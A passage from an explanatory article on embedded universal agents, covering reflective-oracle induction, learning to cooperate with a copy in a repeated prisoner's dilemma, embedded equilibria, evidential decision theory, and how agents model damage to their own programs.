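Cole Wyeth and the team at Google independently arrived at the single distribution over actions and percepts, although Hutter is an author on both groups' work. The team had done most of its work before it learned of the 2025 paper on the grain-of-truth problem, and the two groups have since planned to work together. Wyeth regards the differences between his proposal and the team's reflective-oracle version as mostly technical. He places the inductor halfway between reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction and logical induction, a market-based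 theory of belief for reasoners with limited computation.

### Learning to cooperate with a copy

The main result about games concerns an agent that plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, where neither knows that the other is a copy. In the paper's version, each agent earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. The agents care only about the next reward, so neither can gain by building a reputation.

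Each agent gives prior probability $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other agent shares its policy. It gives the remaining $1-\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the two policies are independent draws from a common prior over deterministic policies. Let $m_k$ be the probability that a policy drawn from this prior defects in each of the first $k$ rounds if the other agent does too.

If the other agent is a copy, cooperating earns 1 more than defecting, because the copy will do the same. If the other agent is independent, cooperating earns 1 less, whatever the other does. An embedded agent therefore cooperates as soon as it considers a copy more likely than not. After $k$ rounds of mutual defection, its belief in a copy is

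$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

because copies always match, while an independent agent would have defected $k$ times only with probability $m_k$. Take $\alpha=0.2$ and the following values of $m_k$:

| Round | $m_k$ before the round | Belief in a copy | Action of both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

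From the fourth round on, both agents cooperate forever, since each further match strengthens their belief in a copy. The policy "defect three times, then cooperate" is in the class, so each agent has a grain of truth. But cooperation depends on the prior over policies. If it gave 25% or more to unconditional defection, $m_k$ would never fall below 0.25, the belief in a copy would never exceed 1/2, and the agents would defect forever.

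The agent loses little here if it wrongly believes its opponent is a copy. Against a machine that always defects, the agent would also cooperate in the fourth round and get 0 instead of 1. That single mismatch would refute the copy hypothesis, and the agent would defect from then on.

### What the new equilibria add

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of this game, so the paper introduces new equilibrium concepts. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents also agree on what would happen if one of them did something it never does. They derive these predictions from a shared distribution over the universes considered possible, for example those in which both players run the same program.

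Embedded agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in a known repeated game if their mixtures give every history a positive probability. If all agents also have the same mixture, their play approaches that of an embedded equilibrium. Some subjective embedded equilibria, however, lead to play that no embedded equilibrium produces. This differs from the case of decoupled agents, for whom Kalai and Lehrer had shown that subjective equilibria lead to the same play as Nash equilibria in repeated games.

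The abstract of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* claims that self-prediction makes possible forms of cooperation that "classical decoupled agents" cannot attain. The paper's own analysis limits this claim to decoupled agents that know the other player moves independently of their current action. In the general setting, where agents also have to learn how their environment works, a decoupled agent can hypothesize that the environment copies its moves. If it gives this hypothesis a prior weight of 0.2 and otherwise has the same beliefs as before, it goes through the same four rounds and also ends up cooperating.

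According to the paper, the two agents cooperate for different reasons. The decoupled agent falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other agent's, whereas the embedded agent correctly treats its choice as evidence of what the other will do. Giving the copying environment a high weight would also be ad hoc, while a high weight for identical agents follows from their short description. This is a good argument for the embedded prior, but it doesn't show that a decoupled agent couldn't cooperate with its copy, since reflective AIXI's class already contains the copying environment.

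Subjective embedded equilibrium is also a very weak concept in the general setting, because any deterministic policies in any multi-agent environment are such an equilibrium under some beliefs. The two dogmatic agents that play matching pennies badly forever would qualify. Thompson sampling solved this problem for decoupled agents, and the paper leaves adapting it to embedded agents for future research.

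### Actions the agent does not expect to take

An agent cannot condition on an action to which it gives probability zero, so *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* requires a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that the mixture must give every finite history a positive probability. The mixture meets this requirement if it includes a universe that produces actions and percepts at random. Wyeth notes that reflective-oracle Solomonoff induction also never gives a finite history probability zero, so his agent never has to divide by zero, even if it reads its own source code.

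The probabilities can still become extremely small, and Wyeth considers the consequences an open problem. When they do, the agent judges an unlikely action by the unusual circumstances in which it would take it. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take the left door, which earns 0.5, although the right door would earn 0.9. It gives probability $10^{-6}$ to taking the right door by a harmless slip, and $10^{-5}$ to taking it because its hardware is damaged, in which case it would earn nothing. Given that it takes the right door, damage is ten times as likely as a slip, so it values that door at $0.9/11$, or about 0.08. It therefore goes left every time and never corrects this estimate.

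In an exact equilibrium, an untaken action can have probability zero, which leaves probabilities conditional on it undefined, so the paper defines them by a limit. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, suppose an agent believes that both players cooperate with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and both defect with probability $\varepsilon$. However small $\varepsilon$ is, defecting implies that the other player defects too, so the agent does better by cooperating, which earns 2 rather than 1. If the agent instead assigns the $\varepsilon$ to defecting alone, defecting implies that the other player cooperates, and it earns 3. Both beliefs approach certainty of mutual cooperation as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the agent could not decide between them by observing mutual cooperation. The definition of an embedded equilibrium settles the choice by assuming a shared distribution.

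Critics of evidential decision theory also object that it can favor actions that are evidence of a good outcome over actions that would improve the outcome. Suppose a robot's battery is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and that robots with faulty batteries visit the charger on 90% of days and those with sound ones on 10%. A day is worth 0.8 with a sound battery and 0.2 with a faulty one, and a visit adds 0.1 in either case. If the robot conditions on its own action, it expects $0.9\cdot0.2+0.1\cdot0.8+0.1=0.36$ from a visit and 0.74 from staying away. It therefore stays away, although a visit would help either way.

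Here experience can correct the error. Once the robot has learned from its rewards whether the battery is sound, visiting the charger gives it no further evidence about the battery, so it goes. The error may last if nothing the agent observes can reveal the common cause. A causal version of the embedded agent would update its beliefs on percepts but not on its own actions. It would visit the charger from the start but also defect against its copy. The paper uses the evidential version because it allows this cooperation, and because language models and similar systems also learn conditional probabilities rather than the effects of interventions.

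### Damage to the agent's program

A universe can include a change to the agent itself. In one hypothesis, the agent's actions follow its policy for 99 steps and then become random because a crate has fallen on its processor. None of AIXI's hypotheses can describe such a change.

Whether an agent uses such a hypothesis depends on how far ahead it plans. Self-AIXI and Wyeth's agent, which plan one step ahead, can learn that they lose control in a radioactive room and stay out of it. The embedded agent with unlimited planning also has a self-model, but it ignores that model when choosing a policy because it assumes it will carry out whatever it plans, so it repeats AIXI's mistake in the radioactive room. Versions that plan further ahead over time avoid the swimmer's trap, but once they plan two steps ahead, they also expect to drive straight through the room.

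Wyeth models damage as a function that can replace the agent's chosen action with another. Suppose a machine with the oracle can compute this function, the agent's policy and the environment, and the function always gives every action at least some fixed minimum probability. The agent then learns the true values of its actions, with the damage taken into account, and in the limit chooses nearly the best one whenever it is in control. However, if a fault always swaps left and right, an agent that wants to go left still chooses left and goes right. *Hardened AIXI*, an earlier design by Wyeth and Hutter, can compensate for such a swap because it tracks both its intended actions and those that occurred. Wyeth considers his agent's response reasonable, since its rule specifies which action it wants to occur.

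The reflective universal inductor can also represent the agent's destruction. A universe may stop producing output, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* interprets the missing probability as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. A reflective oracle would instead assign this probability to further actions and percepts, so the agent would expect its history to continue.
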